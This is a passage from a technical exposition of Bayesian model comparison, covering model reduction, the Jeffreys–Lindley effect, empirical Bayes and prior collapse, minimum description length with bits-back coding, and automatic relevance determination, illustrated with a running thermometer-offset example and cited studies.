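Twenty regressors give about a million possible models, and 64 connections give too many to score. For large problems, Friston and Penny use a *greedy search*, which picks out the parameters that seem least necessary, scores every combination of those, discards the redundant ones and repeats. This search can miss the best model because it never reconsiders a discarded parameter.

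Two later papers compared the shortcut with refitting. Rosa, Friston and Penny (2012), in *Post-hoc selection of dynamic causal models*, simulated data from one of 128 versions of a three-region brain model. The versions differed in which connections attention could alter. Fitting all 128 took about five hours, while fitting only the full model took less than two minutes. The log evidences from the two methods had a correlation of almost 1, and both methods ranked the true model first.

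For the other comparison, Friston, Litvak and colleagues (2016) simulated brain recordings from 16 people and compared eight models (*Bayesian model reduction and empirical Bayes for group (DCM) studies*). Fitting each model separately led to the wrong choice, while reduction from the full model led to the right one. They suspect that the separate fits got stuck at local optima, which the full model's extra parameters helped it escape. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and one simulated group is not much evidence that reduction is generally more reliable.

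### Where the shortcut fails

The method cannot compare models that assume different kinds of noise, because the likelihood has to cancel. Rosa and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. Refitting estimates the noise level again for each model, while reduction keeps the estimate from the full model. When they compared the full model with a much smaller one and the signal was strong, reduction gave smaller differences in evidence than refitting, although both methods chose the same model.

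The full model's prior must also be nonzero wherever a candidate prior is, because otherwise the ratio p̃(θ)/p(θ) is undefined. An analyst can therefore go from "some offset" to "no offset" but not back. A candidate prior can still be wider than the original. For example, the technician could use the same formulas to move from a variance of 1 to 100.

Even when the full model covers a candidate, the estimate may be poor if the old posterior has little probability where the new prior has a lot. For example, less than a millionth of the technician's posterior lies above 2 degrees, and the evidence for a prior concentrated around 2.5 degrees would depend entirely on that part. This isn't a problem in her case, because her posterior really is normal and the formula is exact. In most applications, though, the posterior is an approximation, and approximations tend to be least accurate in the tails.

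Oberauer, Musfeld and Aust (2026), in *Reliability, bias, and computational cost of estimating the Bayes factor*, measured this for Savage–Dickey ratios estimated from random posterior draws. The estimates became more variable, and for most methods more biased, as the tested value moved further into the tail. With about 100,000 draws the errors were small. At a true ratio of 100 to 1, treating the posterior as normal gave an estimate about 5% too low. But for a skewed posterior with heavy tails, a normal approximation could overstate the density by a factor of 20 or more, which is enough on its own to create or remove what most users of the method would call strong evidence.

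### The starting prior sets the price

The main objection to the method is that the evidence for removing a parameter depends on the width of its original prior, even when every calculation is exact. The table shows this for the second thermometer, with the same readings in every row.

| Prior variance of the offset | Estimated offset (degrees) | Log evidence for "exactly 0" over "some offset" (nats) | Odds for "exactly 0" |
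|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 1.06 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.21 | 9 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 4.51 | 91 to 1 |

After ten readings that averaged half a degree too high, a technician who had chosen a prior variance of 10,000 to be open-minded would conclude that the thermometer almost certainly has no offset. The first thermometer is more troubling, because this variance turns its 1.7 nats in favour of an offset into 2.6 nats against one.

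Almost all of this change is in the complexity. Once the prior is much wider than the likelihood, multiplying its variance by 100 adds ½ ln 100, or 2.30 nats, to the complexity penalty for keeping the parameter. If Friston and Penny had set the prior variance in their regression to 800 instead of 8, each regressor would have needed to improve the fit by about 2.3 nats more to stay in the model.

This is the *Jeffreys–Lindley effect*, named after the statisticians Harold Jeffreys and Dennis Lindley. *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Villa and Walker, 2015) describes how the posterior probability of the exact value tends to 1 as the variance of the alternative goes to infinity, whatever the data. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) notes that Lindley's result holds for any positive prior probability of the exact value.

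The better-known version of the effect concerns sample size. Let t be the average of n readings divided by its standard error. If the prior variance equals the noise variance, a formula in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) gives the log evidence for "exactly 0" as

½ ln(1 + n) − t² / [2(1 + 1/n)]

At t = 1.96, a conventional test rejects zero at the 5% level for any n. The formula also favours an offset with ten readings, by 0.55 nats, but with 100,000 readings it favours exactly zero, by 3.84 nats. This is because the average is then only 0.006 degrees, and a prior that spreads offsets over a degree or so gives little probability to offsets that small.

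*Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) argues in response that t does not stay fixed as data accumulate. If there is a real offset, t grows with n and both tests eventually detect it, so conflicts become very rare in large samples. This is a good answer to the sample-size version of the problem, but it doesn't help someone who has ten readings and must choose a prior variance.

*On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) argues that there is no paradox. If the alternative says almost nothing about where the parameter lies, the only definite information left is that it might equal the exact value. On this view, the calculation correctly answers a badly posed question, and we should not use infinitely wide priors when testing exact values. The argument is right, but it excludes only absurd widths. A prior variance of 10,000 represents a belief that offsets are typically about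 100 degrees, which no technician holds. Reasonable people could still disagree about whether the variance should be 0.25 or 4.

*50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) mentions one way to avoid the problem, which is to replace the exact value with an interval and use a single prior throughout. The technician could ask how probable it is that the offset is within 0.1 degrees of zero. The answer is 9% with a prior variance of 1 and 7% with a variance of 10,000, so the prior's width barely matters. But a single smooth prior cannot express a serious belief that many thermometers have no offset.

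Another reply is to estimate the width from the data. Friston and Penny optimise the prior's mean and variance, which is quick with the reduction formulas because trial values don't need new fits. For the second thermometer, with the prior mean at zero, the best variance is 0.15, which makes an offset more probable than no offset by only 0.29 nats, or odds of 1.3 to 1. No other normal prior centred on zero gives stronger evidence for an offset from these readings. The 4.51 nats against an offset therefore came almost entirely from the choice of width.

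Estimating the prior's width avoids an arbitrary choice, but a single offset is not enough to estimate it well. The analyst must also restrict the form of the prior, for instance by giving several parameters a common variance, because otherwise it would collapse onto the best-fitting value. A more modest precaution is to repeat the comparison with several widths, as *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* did with narrow, medium and wide priors for eight psychological models. The width changed the evidence, but the same model ranked first each time.

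### Weighing several models

To turn free energies into degrees of belief, the analyst also needs the prior over models, p(m). The weight of model m is

w(m) = p(m) exp(−F_m) / Σ_k p(k) exp(−F_k)

where the sum runs over all the models under consideration. If each free energy equals the negative log evidence, these weights are the exact posterior probabilities of the models.

With equal prior probabilities, the technician's weights are 52% for "no offset" and 48% for an offset with a prior variance of 1. If the technician instead uses the maker's figure that nine in ten thermometers have no offset, the weight for "no offset" rises to 91%. Changing the variance of the prior over the offset also affects the result. An increase from 1 to 100 shifts the final odds as much as changing the prior odds from even to 8.5 to 1.

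The analyst can then select the model with the greatest weight or average all the models' predictions. If the technician gives the models equal prior probabilities and selects one, her estimate of the offset is zero. If the readings had averaged 0.52 degrees instead of 0.50, she would have selected the other model and her estimate would have jumped to 0.47. Averaging the predictions gives an estimate of 0.22 for the actual readings, which would rise only slightly if the readings averaged 0.52.

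FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston (2014), in *Model averaging, optimal inference, and habit formation*, say that averaging over models is optimal because it uses all the available information, and that selecting one model is a close approximation when that model is far ahead. The threshold for selection is a matter of judgement. At the usual threshold of 3 nats, the weaker of two models still has a weight of about 5%. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* sets the threshold at 16 nats, or odds of about 9 million to 1, at which the average and the selected model are practically the same.

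Real data are often much less decisive. When Rosa and colleagues applied their 128 models to a real brain scan, the best had a posterior probability of only about 16%, leaving 84% spread across the others. In such cases, asking about one parameter at a time is more informative. Friston and colleagues did this in their 2018 regression by adding up the probabilities of all the models that included a given regressor. Of the regressors that the best model kept, one had a probability of only 85%, while the others were close to 100%.

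The priors still affect the averaged estimate, because they determine the weights. With a prior variance of 10,000 for the offset, the technician's averaged estimate falls from 0.22 to 0.005 degrees. Giving every model equal probability is not neutral either. In Friston and Penny's regression, it amounts to giving each of the twelve regressors an independent 50% chance of being relevant, so the prior probability that none is relevant is 1 in 4,096. Spreading the prior evenly over the number of relevant regressors, from none to twelve, would have made it 1 in 13. The free energies are the same under both priors over models, so they cannot be used to choose between them.

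## What happens when the prior is free to follow the data

Every search for a better prior so far has limited which priors were allowed. The technician varied the width of her prior but kept it normal and centred on zero, and Friston and Penny let each variance in their regression take only two values. Without such limits, minimising free energy no longer penalises complexity and reduces to maximum likelihood, the older practice of choosing the parameter value that best fits the data.

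### How the trade-off disappears

Suppose an analyst can choose both the approximate posterior Q and the prior. For any Q, the prior with the lowest complexity is Q itself, because complexity is the divergence of Q from the prior, which is zero when the two are equal. Minimising free energy then means maximising accuracy, which is the average log likelihood under Q. An average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so the best Q puts all its probability on the best-fitting parameter value, θ̂. The prior equals Q, so it also puts all its probability on θ̂, and the free energy is −ln p(y | θ̂).

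The exact evidence behaves in the same way, so the approximation does not cause this behaviour. The evidence is the likelihood averaged over the prior, so it cannot exceed the likelihood at θ̂, and a prior concentrated at θ̂ reaches that limit.

Friston and Penny give this argument themselves and call the result intuitive, since maximum likelihood gives the best estimate available from unconstrained data. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* adds that the prior is generally chosen from a set of candidates. Without that set, the prior closest to the posterior is always the posterior itself.

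The technician could cause the collapse by reusing her data. Her second thermometer's ten readings averaged 0.5 degrees, and a prior of mean 0 and variance 1 gave a log evidence of −0.06 nats relative to "exactly 0". If she uses the resulting posterior as her prior and analyses the same readings again, the log evidence rises to 0.92. A third analysis raises it to 1.05, and after many more it approaches 1.25. Her posterior narrows each time, and after ten analyses its standard deviation is 0.10 degrees, about what she would get from 100 real readings.

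She can also reach the limit by letting the data set more of the prior's hyperparameters.

| What the data may set | Best prior | Log evidence relative to "exactly 0" (nats) | Estimated offset | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Mean 0, variance 1 (fixed) | −0.06 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| The variance | Mean 0, variance 0.15 | +0.29 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| The mean and the variance | Mean 0.5, variance 0 | +1.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

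Every row uses the same ten noisy readings, but in the last row they make her certain that the offset is exactly half a degree.

The extra freedom would also lead her to favour an offset more often when the thermometer is perfect. Suppose the true offset is zero and she repeats the ten readings many times. With the prior variance fixed at 1, the model that allows an offset has higher evidence than "exactly 0" in about 10% of the tests. If she estimates the prior variance from the readings, this happens in about 32% of them, whenever the average is more than one standard error from zero. If she also estimates the prior mean, it happens practically every time, and the log evidence is higher by half a nat on average. The formula for free energy is the same in all three cases, so the preference for simpler models must come from the restrictions on the prior.

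The collapse has one use, which is that it puts a limit on how much the choice of prior can matter. With these readings, no prior can put an offset more than 1.25 nats ahead of "exactly 0", which is odds of about 3.5 to 1. So no choice of prior could make the readings strong evidence for an offset.

### A prior over priors

One restraint is a hyperprior, p(λ), over the hyperparameters. Q then has to cover the hyperparameters as well, and free energy gains a term:

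F = KL(Q(λ) ‖ p(λ)) + E_Q[KL(Q(θ | λ) ‖ p(θ | λ))] − E_Q[ln p(y | θ)]

The first term penalises changes in belief about which prior to use. If K candidate priors are equally probable at the start and the analyst settles on one, the penalty is ln K.

Suppose the technician has 41 candidate priors, each of which puts all its probability on a single offset, from −2 to 2 degrees in steps of 0.1. The candidate at 0.5 fits best, and its free energy is 1.25 nats lower than that of "exactly 0". But selecting it from 41 adds a penalty of 3.71 nats, so its total is 2.46 nats higher. If she instead keeps all 41 and weights them by their posterior probabilities, the total is only 0.39 nats higher than for "exactly 0". The readings do not distinguish 0.5 very well from 0.4 or 0.6, so choosing one value adds a penalty for precision that the data do not support.

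A hyperprior over 41 priors, each certain of one offset, is equivalent to a prior over the offset. The technician still has to justify the range from −2 to 2 and the equal weights. If she also fits the hyperprior to the data, it will put all its weight on the candidate at 0.5, and the prior will collapse again. She could restrict the hyperprior with a prior over hyperpriors, but that prior would need restrictions too. However many levels she adds, all the levels below the top will collapse if the top one is free to follow the data.

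This is a regress, but each further level may matter less than the one below. Suppose the technician returns to a normal prior centred on zero and spreads a hyperprior evenly over the logarithm of its variance, between 0.01 and 100. The log evidence relative to "exactly 0" is then −0.22. Raising the upper limit to 10,000 lowers it by 0.38 nats, to −0.60, whereas raising a fixed variance from 100 to 10,000 lowered it by 2.30 nats. In this example, an arbitrary choice affects the log evidence much less one level up, which is a reasonable practical reason to stop there. The choice still has some effect, and with no upper limit the evidence for an offset would fall to zero.

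### One prior for many cases

Another way to restrain the prior is to make many cases share it. A single prior for a whole batch of thermometers cannot concentrate on the best-fitting value for each one.

The technician's two thermometers had average readings of 0.8 and 0.5 degrees. If any shared prior is allowed, the one with the highest evidence puts all its probability on their midpoint, 0.65. If the second average had been −0.5, the best prior would have had two points of equal weight, at almost exactly 0.80 and −0.50. The best prior changes from one point to two once the averages are more than two standard errors apart, which is 0.63 degrees here. *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2026) similarly proves that, with n cases, no single point can be the best prior if one observation lies far enough above the rest and another lies equally far below.

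Some algebra shows what sharing preserves. Let Q_i be the posterior for case i and Q̄ the average of all n posteriors. Then

Σ KL(Q_i ‖ p) = Σ KL(Q_i ‖ Q̄) + n KL(Q̄ ‖ p)

Only the last term depends on the prior, and it is zero when the prior equals Q̄, so the best shared prior for given posteriors is their average. The other sum is the complexity that no choice of prior can remove. It is zero if there is only one case, which is the collapse again. With more cases, it is positive whenever the posteriors differ, so the free energy includes a penalty for treating cases differently. This complexity never exceeds ln n nats per case, because Q̄ includes each posterior with weight 1/n.

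Replacing the prior with the average posterior changes the posteriors, which changes their average, so the analyst has to repeat the step until the prior stops changing. This is a form of the EM algorithm. Statisticians call the resulting prior the nonparametric maximum likelihood estimator. According to *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (2024), Laird made this estimator practical in 1978 by showing how to compute it with EM.

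The estimated prior is a set of separate points, each with some probability, rather than a smooth curve. Lindsay (1983) proved in *The Geometry of Mixture Likelihoods* that it has no more points than there are distinct observations. The estimate can reach that limit when the observations are widely spaced. A prior with n points has 2n − 1 adjustable numbers, so it can seriously overfit the data.

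Ordinary samples stay far below this limit. Polyanskiy and Wu (2020), in *Self-regularizing Property of Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimator in Mixture Models*, studied observations with normal noise whose true values come from a distribution without heavy tails. They proved that the fitted prior very likely has at most a constant times ln n points. A prior with many fewer points could not always match the distribution of the data closely enough, and n observations would be too few to detect the difference made by many more. This result explains how sharing a prior can keep it simple without an explicit penalty. Polyanskiy and Wu acknowledge mild overfitting, though, because the estimate can use on the order of ln n components even when the data come from a single normal distribution.

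A prior made of points describes uncertainty poorly. If the technician's shared prior had points only at 0.80 and −0.50, she would have to conclude that every further thermometer had one of those two offsets, even one whose readings averaged 0.15. In *Empirical Bayes Estimation and Inference via Smooth Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood*, Kim and Sen (2026) avoid this by replacing each point with a normal curve and estimating the curves' common width from the data. If the true prior is at least that smooth, their estimate approaches it much faster than the unrestricted estimate does. If the true prior has a sharp peak, as the Laplace distribution does, they can guarantee only very slow convergence.

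Kim and Sen also explain why the data alone cannot justify the smoothing. One can put an upper limit on how smooth the true prior is, but no informative lower limit holds for every possible prior. A smooth prior and a prior made of closely spaced points can give almost the same observations, so smoothness has to be assumed. Following earlier statisticians, Kim and Sen call this assumption a bet.

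The analyst must also decide which parameters share a prior. Friston and Penny gave a very small example, a regression in which the noise differed between two halves of the data. Both noise levels shared one prior, and the evidence peaked at a prior variance of about a quarter (on a logarithmic scale). They say that if each noise level had had its own prior, both priors would have collapsed. For the weights of a neural network, Hinton and van Camp suggested separate priors for different groups of weights, or a mixture of normal curves if nobody knows the groups in advance. A mixture can fit weights that cluster around 0 and 1, for instance, which a single normal curve fits badly. But if every weight were its own group, nothing would stop each prior from simply following its weight.

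The same algebra applies to variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress each item, such as an image, into a distribution over a short code and then reconstruct the item from it. The usual prior over codes is a fixed normal distribution. With the reconstruction network and the code distributions held fixed, the prior that minimises free energy is the average of the code distributions over the training set. For 60,000 images this average has 60,000 components, and the code adds at most ln 60,000, or about 11 nats, per image to the free energy. That is enough information to identify one image in a list of 60,000. The shared prior constrains the codes but not the reconstruction network, so a network powerful enough to store the whole list could reproduce the training images perfectly within this limit and be useless on new ones.

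### Using the data twice

A standard objection to empirical Bayes is that it uses the data twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it. The technician who reuses her posterior as a prior clearly does this. Whether the objection applies to ordinary empirical Bayes depends on how much the method leaves out.

Data can legitimately inform both a prior's hyperparameters and the parameters themselves. With a hyperprior, Bayes' rule gives

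p(θ | y) = ∫ p(θ | y, λ) p(λ | y) dλ

This is a single, exact application of Bayes' rule, even though the data appear in both factors. Empirical Bayes departs from it by replacing the distribution over hyperparameters, p(λ | y), with a single estimate. Its error is to ignore the uncertainty in that estimate.

For one thermometer, the error is moderate if the prior's mean stays at zero. With the estimated variance of 0.15, the offset has a posterior mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.24. With the hyperprior that runs from 0.01 to 100, the mean is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.29. Compared with the hyperprior result, treating the estimated variance as known makes the posterior about a sixth too narrow. If the data also set the prior's mean, the posterior's standard deviation falls to zero.

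More cases weaken the objection further. Suppose the technician tests forty thermometers with ten readings each, and the average squared error of their results is 0.35. Noise accounts for 0.10, so she estimates the prior variance as 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.08. Her estimate from the second thermometer alone was 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.35. With the new variance, the second thermometer's estimated offset becomes 0.357 degrees. To avoid using its readings twice, she could estimate the variance from the other thirty-nine thermometers, which would make its estimated offset 0.358 degrees.

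Kim and Sen answer the objection differently, by checking how often the resulting intervals contain the true value. They prove that, under their conditions, the coverage of intervals based on the estimated prior approaches the intended level as the number of cases grows. These intervals can also be much shorter than standard confidence intervals. In data from a 2002 US education survey, their average length was 4.44, compared with 10.07 for the standard intervals. However, the guarantee is an average over cases, so the intervals can contain the true offset for 95% of all thermometers and still do badly for the rare thermometer with a very large offset.

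These replies defend the estimates, but the fitted prior is still not a belief that anyone held before seeing the data. Duersch and Catanach (2021) argue in *Parsimonious Inference* that optimisation is inconsistent with Bayesian probability, because inference produces a distribution over the possible explanations and optimisation keeps only one. They consider picking a single representation a rational *choice* that people make because computing power is limited, and say it should not be confused with rational belief.

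### Paying for the prior as part of a message

Another way to restrain the fitted prior is to treat it as information that somebody has to transmit. An efficient code uses −ln p nats for an outcome of probability p, so any probability distribution can serve as a code. Under Jorma Rissanen's *minimum description length* principle, the best model minimises the combined length of a description of the model and a description of how the data depart from it.

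For neural networks, Hinton and van Camp imagine a sender who has the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender transmits the network's weights and then its errors, so that the receiver can reconstruct the outputs. Weights with many decimal places reduce the errors but take longer to send.

It may seem that sending a whole posterior distribution would cost even more than sending one precise value. It costs less, thanks to a trick called *bits-back coding*, which Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace to Wallace in 1990 and then to Hinton and van Camp. It has four steps:

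1. The sender fits a posterior Q and uses some random bits to pick one precise value from it.
2. She sends that value in a code based on the agreed prior, P, at a cost of −ln P. She then sends the errors.
3. The receiver reconstructs the data and runs the same fitting procedure, which gives him Q.
4. Knowing both Q and the chosen value, he works out which random bits she used. Those bits could have carried another message, so the sender deducts them from the bill, a refund of −ln Q.

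On average, the value adds E_Q[ln Q − ln P] to the length of the message. This is the divergence of Q from P, called the complexity. The errors add the negative of the accuracy, so the total length is the free energy.

The technician can check this with her 41 possible offsets. Sending one of them takes 3.71 nats, of which 2.57 are recovered, so the net length is 1.14 nats. If she makes the steps ten times finer, sending an offset takes 5.99 nats, but 4.87 are recovered, so the net length is 1.12 nats. The extra decimal places barely change the net length because the sender picked them at random.

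Hinton and Zemel apply the idea to codes for images in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*. Their data set had 200 small pictures of curves. One network encoded each picture using one of six units in each of four groups, while another used a single unit out of 24. On new pictures, the first network needed about 7 bits for the code and 18 for the errors, and the second needed 4 for the code and 36 for the errors. The first network therefore had the lower total, 25 bits against 40, despite its longer code.

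These totals leave out the bits needed to send the network, so they are not complete description lengths. Hinton and Zemel acknowledge this, and assume there is so much data that the bits for a network sent only once are negligible. That is doubtful with 200 pictures. Each of the 24 units has 96 outgoing weights, which makes about 2,300 weights, or more than eleven per picture. Even at one bit each, they would add nearly half as much again to the 25 bits. The comparison is still reasonable because the two networks have the same number of units.

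The same omission matters for a fitted prior. Da Costa and colleagues say that maximising the evidence gives a description of minimal length, which is true if the receiver already has the prior. If the sender chose the prior after seeing the data, she must send it too. With a prior concentrated at 0.5, the offset adds nothing to the message's length, but only because the prior already contains it.

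Sending one fitted number takes roughly ½ ln n nats, where n is the number of readings. The standard error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and there is no point in sending the number more precisely than that. The number of values worth distinguishing therefore grows in proportion to √n, and specifying one of them takes ln √n, or ½ ln n, nats plus a constant. For ten readings, ½ ln n is 1.15 nats, and subtracting it cuts the free prior's advantage over "exactly 0" from 1.25 nats to 0.10. This is BIC's penalty for one parameter, applied here to the best fit instead of the fit at the posterior mean. If the true offset were zero, the free prior would beat "exactly 0" in about 13% of tests with the penalty, compared with almost always without it.

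But the constant that this charge leaves out depends on another choice of prior. If the sender and receiver agree that every offset in some range is equally probable, the exact charge is ½ ln n only when the range is about 2.5 degrees wide. For a range of 4 degrees, the charge is 1.62 nats, and "exactly 0" is favoured by 0.37 nats. The result of 0.10 is therefore too close to zero to mean much.

Hinton and van Camp did not count the message length needed to send the mean and variance of their prior over the weights. They could safely ignore it, because a network with 1,000 weights would need only about 7 nats for both, or 0.007 per weight. In the technician's case, leaving out this length is nearly the whole problem.

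Analysts who average over a prior they fixed in advance do not need to add a complexity penalty, because the evidence already includes one. *Against parsimony, again* (2005), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, makes the related point that description length and similar ideas are particularly relevant to models fitted by least squares or maximum likelihood. A model whose prior is fitted without restriction belongs in that group.

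Free energy can also be a poor estimate of the shortest message's length. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier found that variational methods compressed data surprisingly badly with deep networks, and that other codes from the description-length literature did much better. A high free energy may therefore reflect an inefficient encoding of the weights rather than a bad model.

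### Pricing priors by their descriptions

Duersch and Catanach extend the charge from a couple of hyperparameters to the whole description of a prior. Each description, ψ, is a string of symbols, and a symbol chosen from m options adds log₂ m bits to its length. The hyperprior gives ψ a probability of 2 to the power of minus its length, so each extra bit halves the probability. This adapts an older idea, a prior that favours short computer programs. For a single description, their objective amounts to minimising

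length(ψ) + KL(Q ‖ p(θ | ψ)) − E_Q[log₂ p(y | θ)]

with everything in bits. The last two terms are free energy, and the first makes it expensive to tailor the prior to the data. Duersch and Catanach prove that, once an analyst has found the minimum, any alternative that agrees better with the training data must add at least as much complexity as it gains in fit. They call such a purchase *memorisation*.

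The method was tested by fitting polynomials of up to the 20th degree to small data sets. It chose simpler curves than leave-one-out cross-validation did, which scores a model by predicting each point from the others. Without the penalty on description length, the same algorithm produced much longer descriptions. Some of these fitted the training points more closely, but the resulting predictions were poor.

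The number of bits needed to describe a prior depends on the code used. In one of Duersch and Catanach's codes for fractions, ½ takes two bits, ⅜ takes four and 1/16 takes five. A prior concentrated at half a degree Celsius would have a short description in this code. The same offset in Fahrenheit is 0.9 degrees, which has no exact binary fraction and would need a long description. Duersch and Catanach also compared four codes for whole numbers on one of their polynomial data sets, and the totals differed by up to 2.9 bits, a factor of about 7.5. That is less than the usual threshold for preferring one model to another, but enough to reverse a close comparison. Picking the code with the best total on the same data would also be fitting a prior to the data, at a higher level.

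The data could be hidden in the rules of the language itself. Duersch and Catanach give an example in which the first building block of the polynomials is a curve that already passes through the data points. The prior then looks simple because all the complexity is in the building block. They propose writing the rules of each language in a common language and counting the complexity of those rules too. Somebody must still choose the common language, and Duersch and Catanach acknowledge that this leads to an infinite regress.

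One proposal uses a consistency condition to assign probabilities to languages. It assumes that every language in a set can simulate all the others, and that the length of the shortest simulator determines the probability of moving from one language to another. These moves leave exactly one probability distribution over the languages unchanged. If language A can be simulated in B with 10 bits, and B in A with 13, then A is about 8 times as probable as B. Languages that are hard to simulate get little weight, so a language with the data hidden inside it would be penalised.

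The condition determines the weights within a given set of languages, but someone still has to choose the set. Duersch and Catanach accept that the remaining subjectivity lies in this choice, and argue that in practice one should prefer languages that appear simple.

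## Why minimising free energy switches parameters off

The technician's prior collapsed onto half a degree because she fitted both its mean and its variance to the data. If she keeps the mean at zero and fits only the variance, the prior usually keeps some width. For some data, though, the best variance is exactly zero, which fixes the offset at zero and removes it from the model. When every parameter has its own prior variance, minimising free energy can remove most of the parameters, even though free energy changes smoothly with the variances and has no rule for deleting parameters.

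### The slope at zero variance

Let n readings average ȳ, with a noise variance of 1, and let the prior have mean 0 and variance v. The log evidence relative to "exactly 0" is

L(v) = ½ nȳ² · nv/(1 + nv) − ½ ln(1 + nv)

The posterior is exact here, so the free energy falls by the same amount as the log evidence rises. The slope of L is

L′(v) = n(nȳ² − 1 − nv) / [2(1 + nv)²]

This is zero at v = ȳ² − 1/n. If ȳ² is smaller than 1/n, that point lies below zero, where no variance can be. The evidence then falls steadily as v increases from zero, so the best variance is zero itself. In general,

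best v = max(0, ȳ² − 1/n)

When ten readings average 0.5, the slope at zero is 7.5 nats per unit of variance, and the best variance is 0.15. When they average 0.3, the slope is −0.5 and the best variance is 0. The best variance rises above 0 once the average exceeds 0.316, which is one standard error.

Maximising accuracy alone would keep the offset in both cases. At an average of 0.3, increasing the prior variance from zero to 0.001 raises accuracy by 0.0039 nats but raises complexity by 0.0044. At an average of 0.5, the same step raises accuracy by 0.0197 nats and complexity by only 0.0123.

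Möderl, Leitinger and Fleury (2025), in *General Pruning Criteria for Fast SBL*, explain the threshold by the shape of the likelihood. The evidence is the likelihood averaged over the prior. A narrow prior centred on zero gives equal weight to values just above and just below zero, so any slope in the likelihood cancels out and only its curvature matters. If the likelihood curves upwards at zero, widening the prior a little raises the average. A normal curve bends upwards only beyond one standard deviation from its peak, which is why the cut-off is one standard error. Möderl and colleagues prove that upward curvature at zero also guarantees a positive prior variance for many noise distributions and symmetric priors that are not normal.

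### A separate variance for every parameter

*Automatic relevance determination* (ARD) applies the same idea to models with many inputs. David MacKay introduced it for neural networks in the early 1990s. He gave the weights leading out of each input their own prior variance and chose the variances with the highest evidence, which shrank the weights of unhelpful inputs towards zero. Cai (2026) recounts in *Sparsity by Default* that MacKay's method won a 1993 energy-prediction contest with roughly 150 entrants by a substantial margin. Radford Neal developed a version that averages over the variances instead of selecting the best.

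Tipping (2001) gave every weight in a regression its own variance, an approach known as *sparse Bayesian learning*, and most of the weights went to zero during fitting. Faul and Tipping, in *Analysis of Sparse Bayesian Learning*, then showed that these zeros are exact. Write the data as y = Σ wᵢφᵢ + noise, where φᵢ lists the values of regressor i, and let C₋ᵢ be the covariance matrix that the model predicts for the data when weight i is zero. Two numbers decide whether the weight stays:

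Sᵢ = φᵢᵀ C₋ᵢ⁻¹ φᵢ

Qᵢ = φᵢᵀ C₋ᵢ⁻¹ y

If Qᵢ² is greater than Sᵢ, the best prior variance is (Qᵢ² − Sᵢ)/Sᵢ². Otherwise it is zero. Given the current priors on the other weights, Qᵢ/Sᵢ is the estimate the weight would have under a flat prior, and 1/√Sᵢ is its standard error. The weight therefore stays in the model if that estimate is more than one standard error from zero. In the technician's case, φ is a column of ten ones, so S is 10 and Q is 5, and the formula gives (25 − 10)/100, or 0.15, as before.

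The fitting procedure is a loop:

1. Start with a noise variance and a small set of weights, or none.
2. Pick a weight and compute Q and S, holding all the other variances fixed.
3. If Q² exceeds S, set the weight's variance to its best value, adding the weight to the model if it was out. If not, remove it.
4. Update the posterior and repeat until no change raises the evidence.

*Fast Marginal Likelihood Maximisation for Sparse Bayesian Models* (Tipping and Faul, 2003) introduced a much faster algorithm that adds and deletes weights one at a time. No step can lower the evidence, and a deleted weight can return later, unlike in Friston and Penny's greedy search. The algorithm can still stop at a local optimum, and its threshold for keeping a weight is accurate only if the noise estimate is. *A Sparse Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Estimation of Interaction Kernels* (2025) warns that the model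 fits badly early in a greedy search, which distorts the noise estimate and, in turn, the later updates.

ARD is less clear-cut in Gaussian process regression, which puts a prior on a whole function instead of on a list of weights. Each input has a lengthscale, roughly the distance it must change before the function changes much, and an irrelevant input should have an infinite one. In Cai's example, with 120 data points and two inputs, the relevant input had a fitted lengthscale of about 1.7 and the irrelevant one about 140. The optimiser stops at a large finite value because the objective flattens as the lengthscale grows. The result is a ranking of inputs, and the analyst has to choose a cutoff. One way is to add an artificial input known to be irrelevant and keep only the inputs that are clearly more relevant than it.

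The ranking can also mislead, because a lengthscale measures how quickly the function varies rather than how much an input contributes to predictions. ARD therefore tends to rank a curved effect above an equally important linear one. Cai also tested three relevant inputs alongside a growing number of irrelevant ones, using 150 data points. The two stronger inputs stood out even among 40 irrelevant ones, but the weakest became hard to tell apart from them.

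### Mixture components that empty

Mixture models can switch off whole components in a similar way. Suppose the technician wrongly suspects that her ten readings, which average 0.5, come from two sources with different offsets. She uses a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1 for each offset, and a Dirichlet prior with equal counts for the proportions of the two sources. She fits the model with a mean-field approximation, which assigns each reading a probability of belonging to each source.

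If one source takes all the readings, the other source's offset adds no complexity, because the data contain no information about it. If the sources share the readings equally, the model has to learn both offsets, even though they turn out to be the same.

The prior counts determine which solution has the lower free energy. With counts of 0.1, leaving one source empty gives a free energy 2.4 nats lower than using both. With counts of 2, using both is lower by 1.9 nats, because this prior favours proportions in which both sources contribute. When there are many readings, the switch happens at a count of 1. Surplus components therefore empty only if the prior on the proportions allows it. A poor approximation can also empty components when the exact evidence favours keeping them. In the clustering example with eight components that Friston and colleagues used, removing the last surplus component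 required a separate merging rule.

### The penalty behind the zeros

Many other methods obtain sparse estimates by adding a penalty on the weights to the squared error. The *lasso* penalises the sum of their absolute sizes. Another penalty counts the nonzero weights, which is closer to what most people mean by sparsity but usually far too hard to optimise. Wipf and Nagarajan (2007), in *A New View of Automatic Relevance Determination*, worked out which penalty ARD applies. They proved that its estimates are exactly those that minimise

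‖y − Σ wᵢφᵢ‖² + λ h(w)

where λ is the noise variance and h is a penalty that rises steeply near zero and flattens out as a weight grows.

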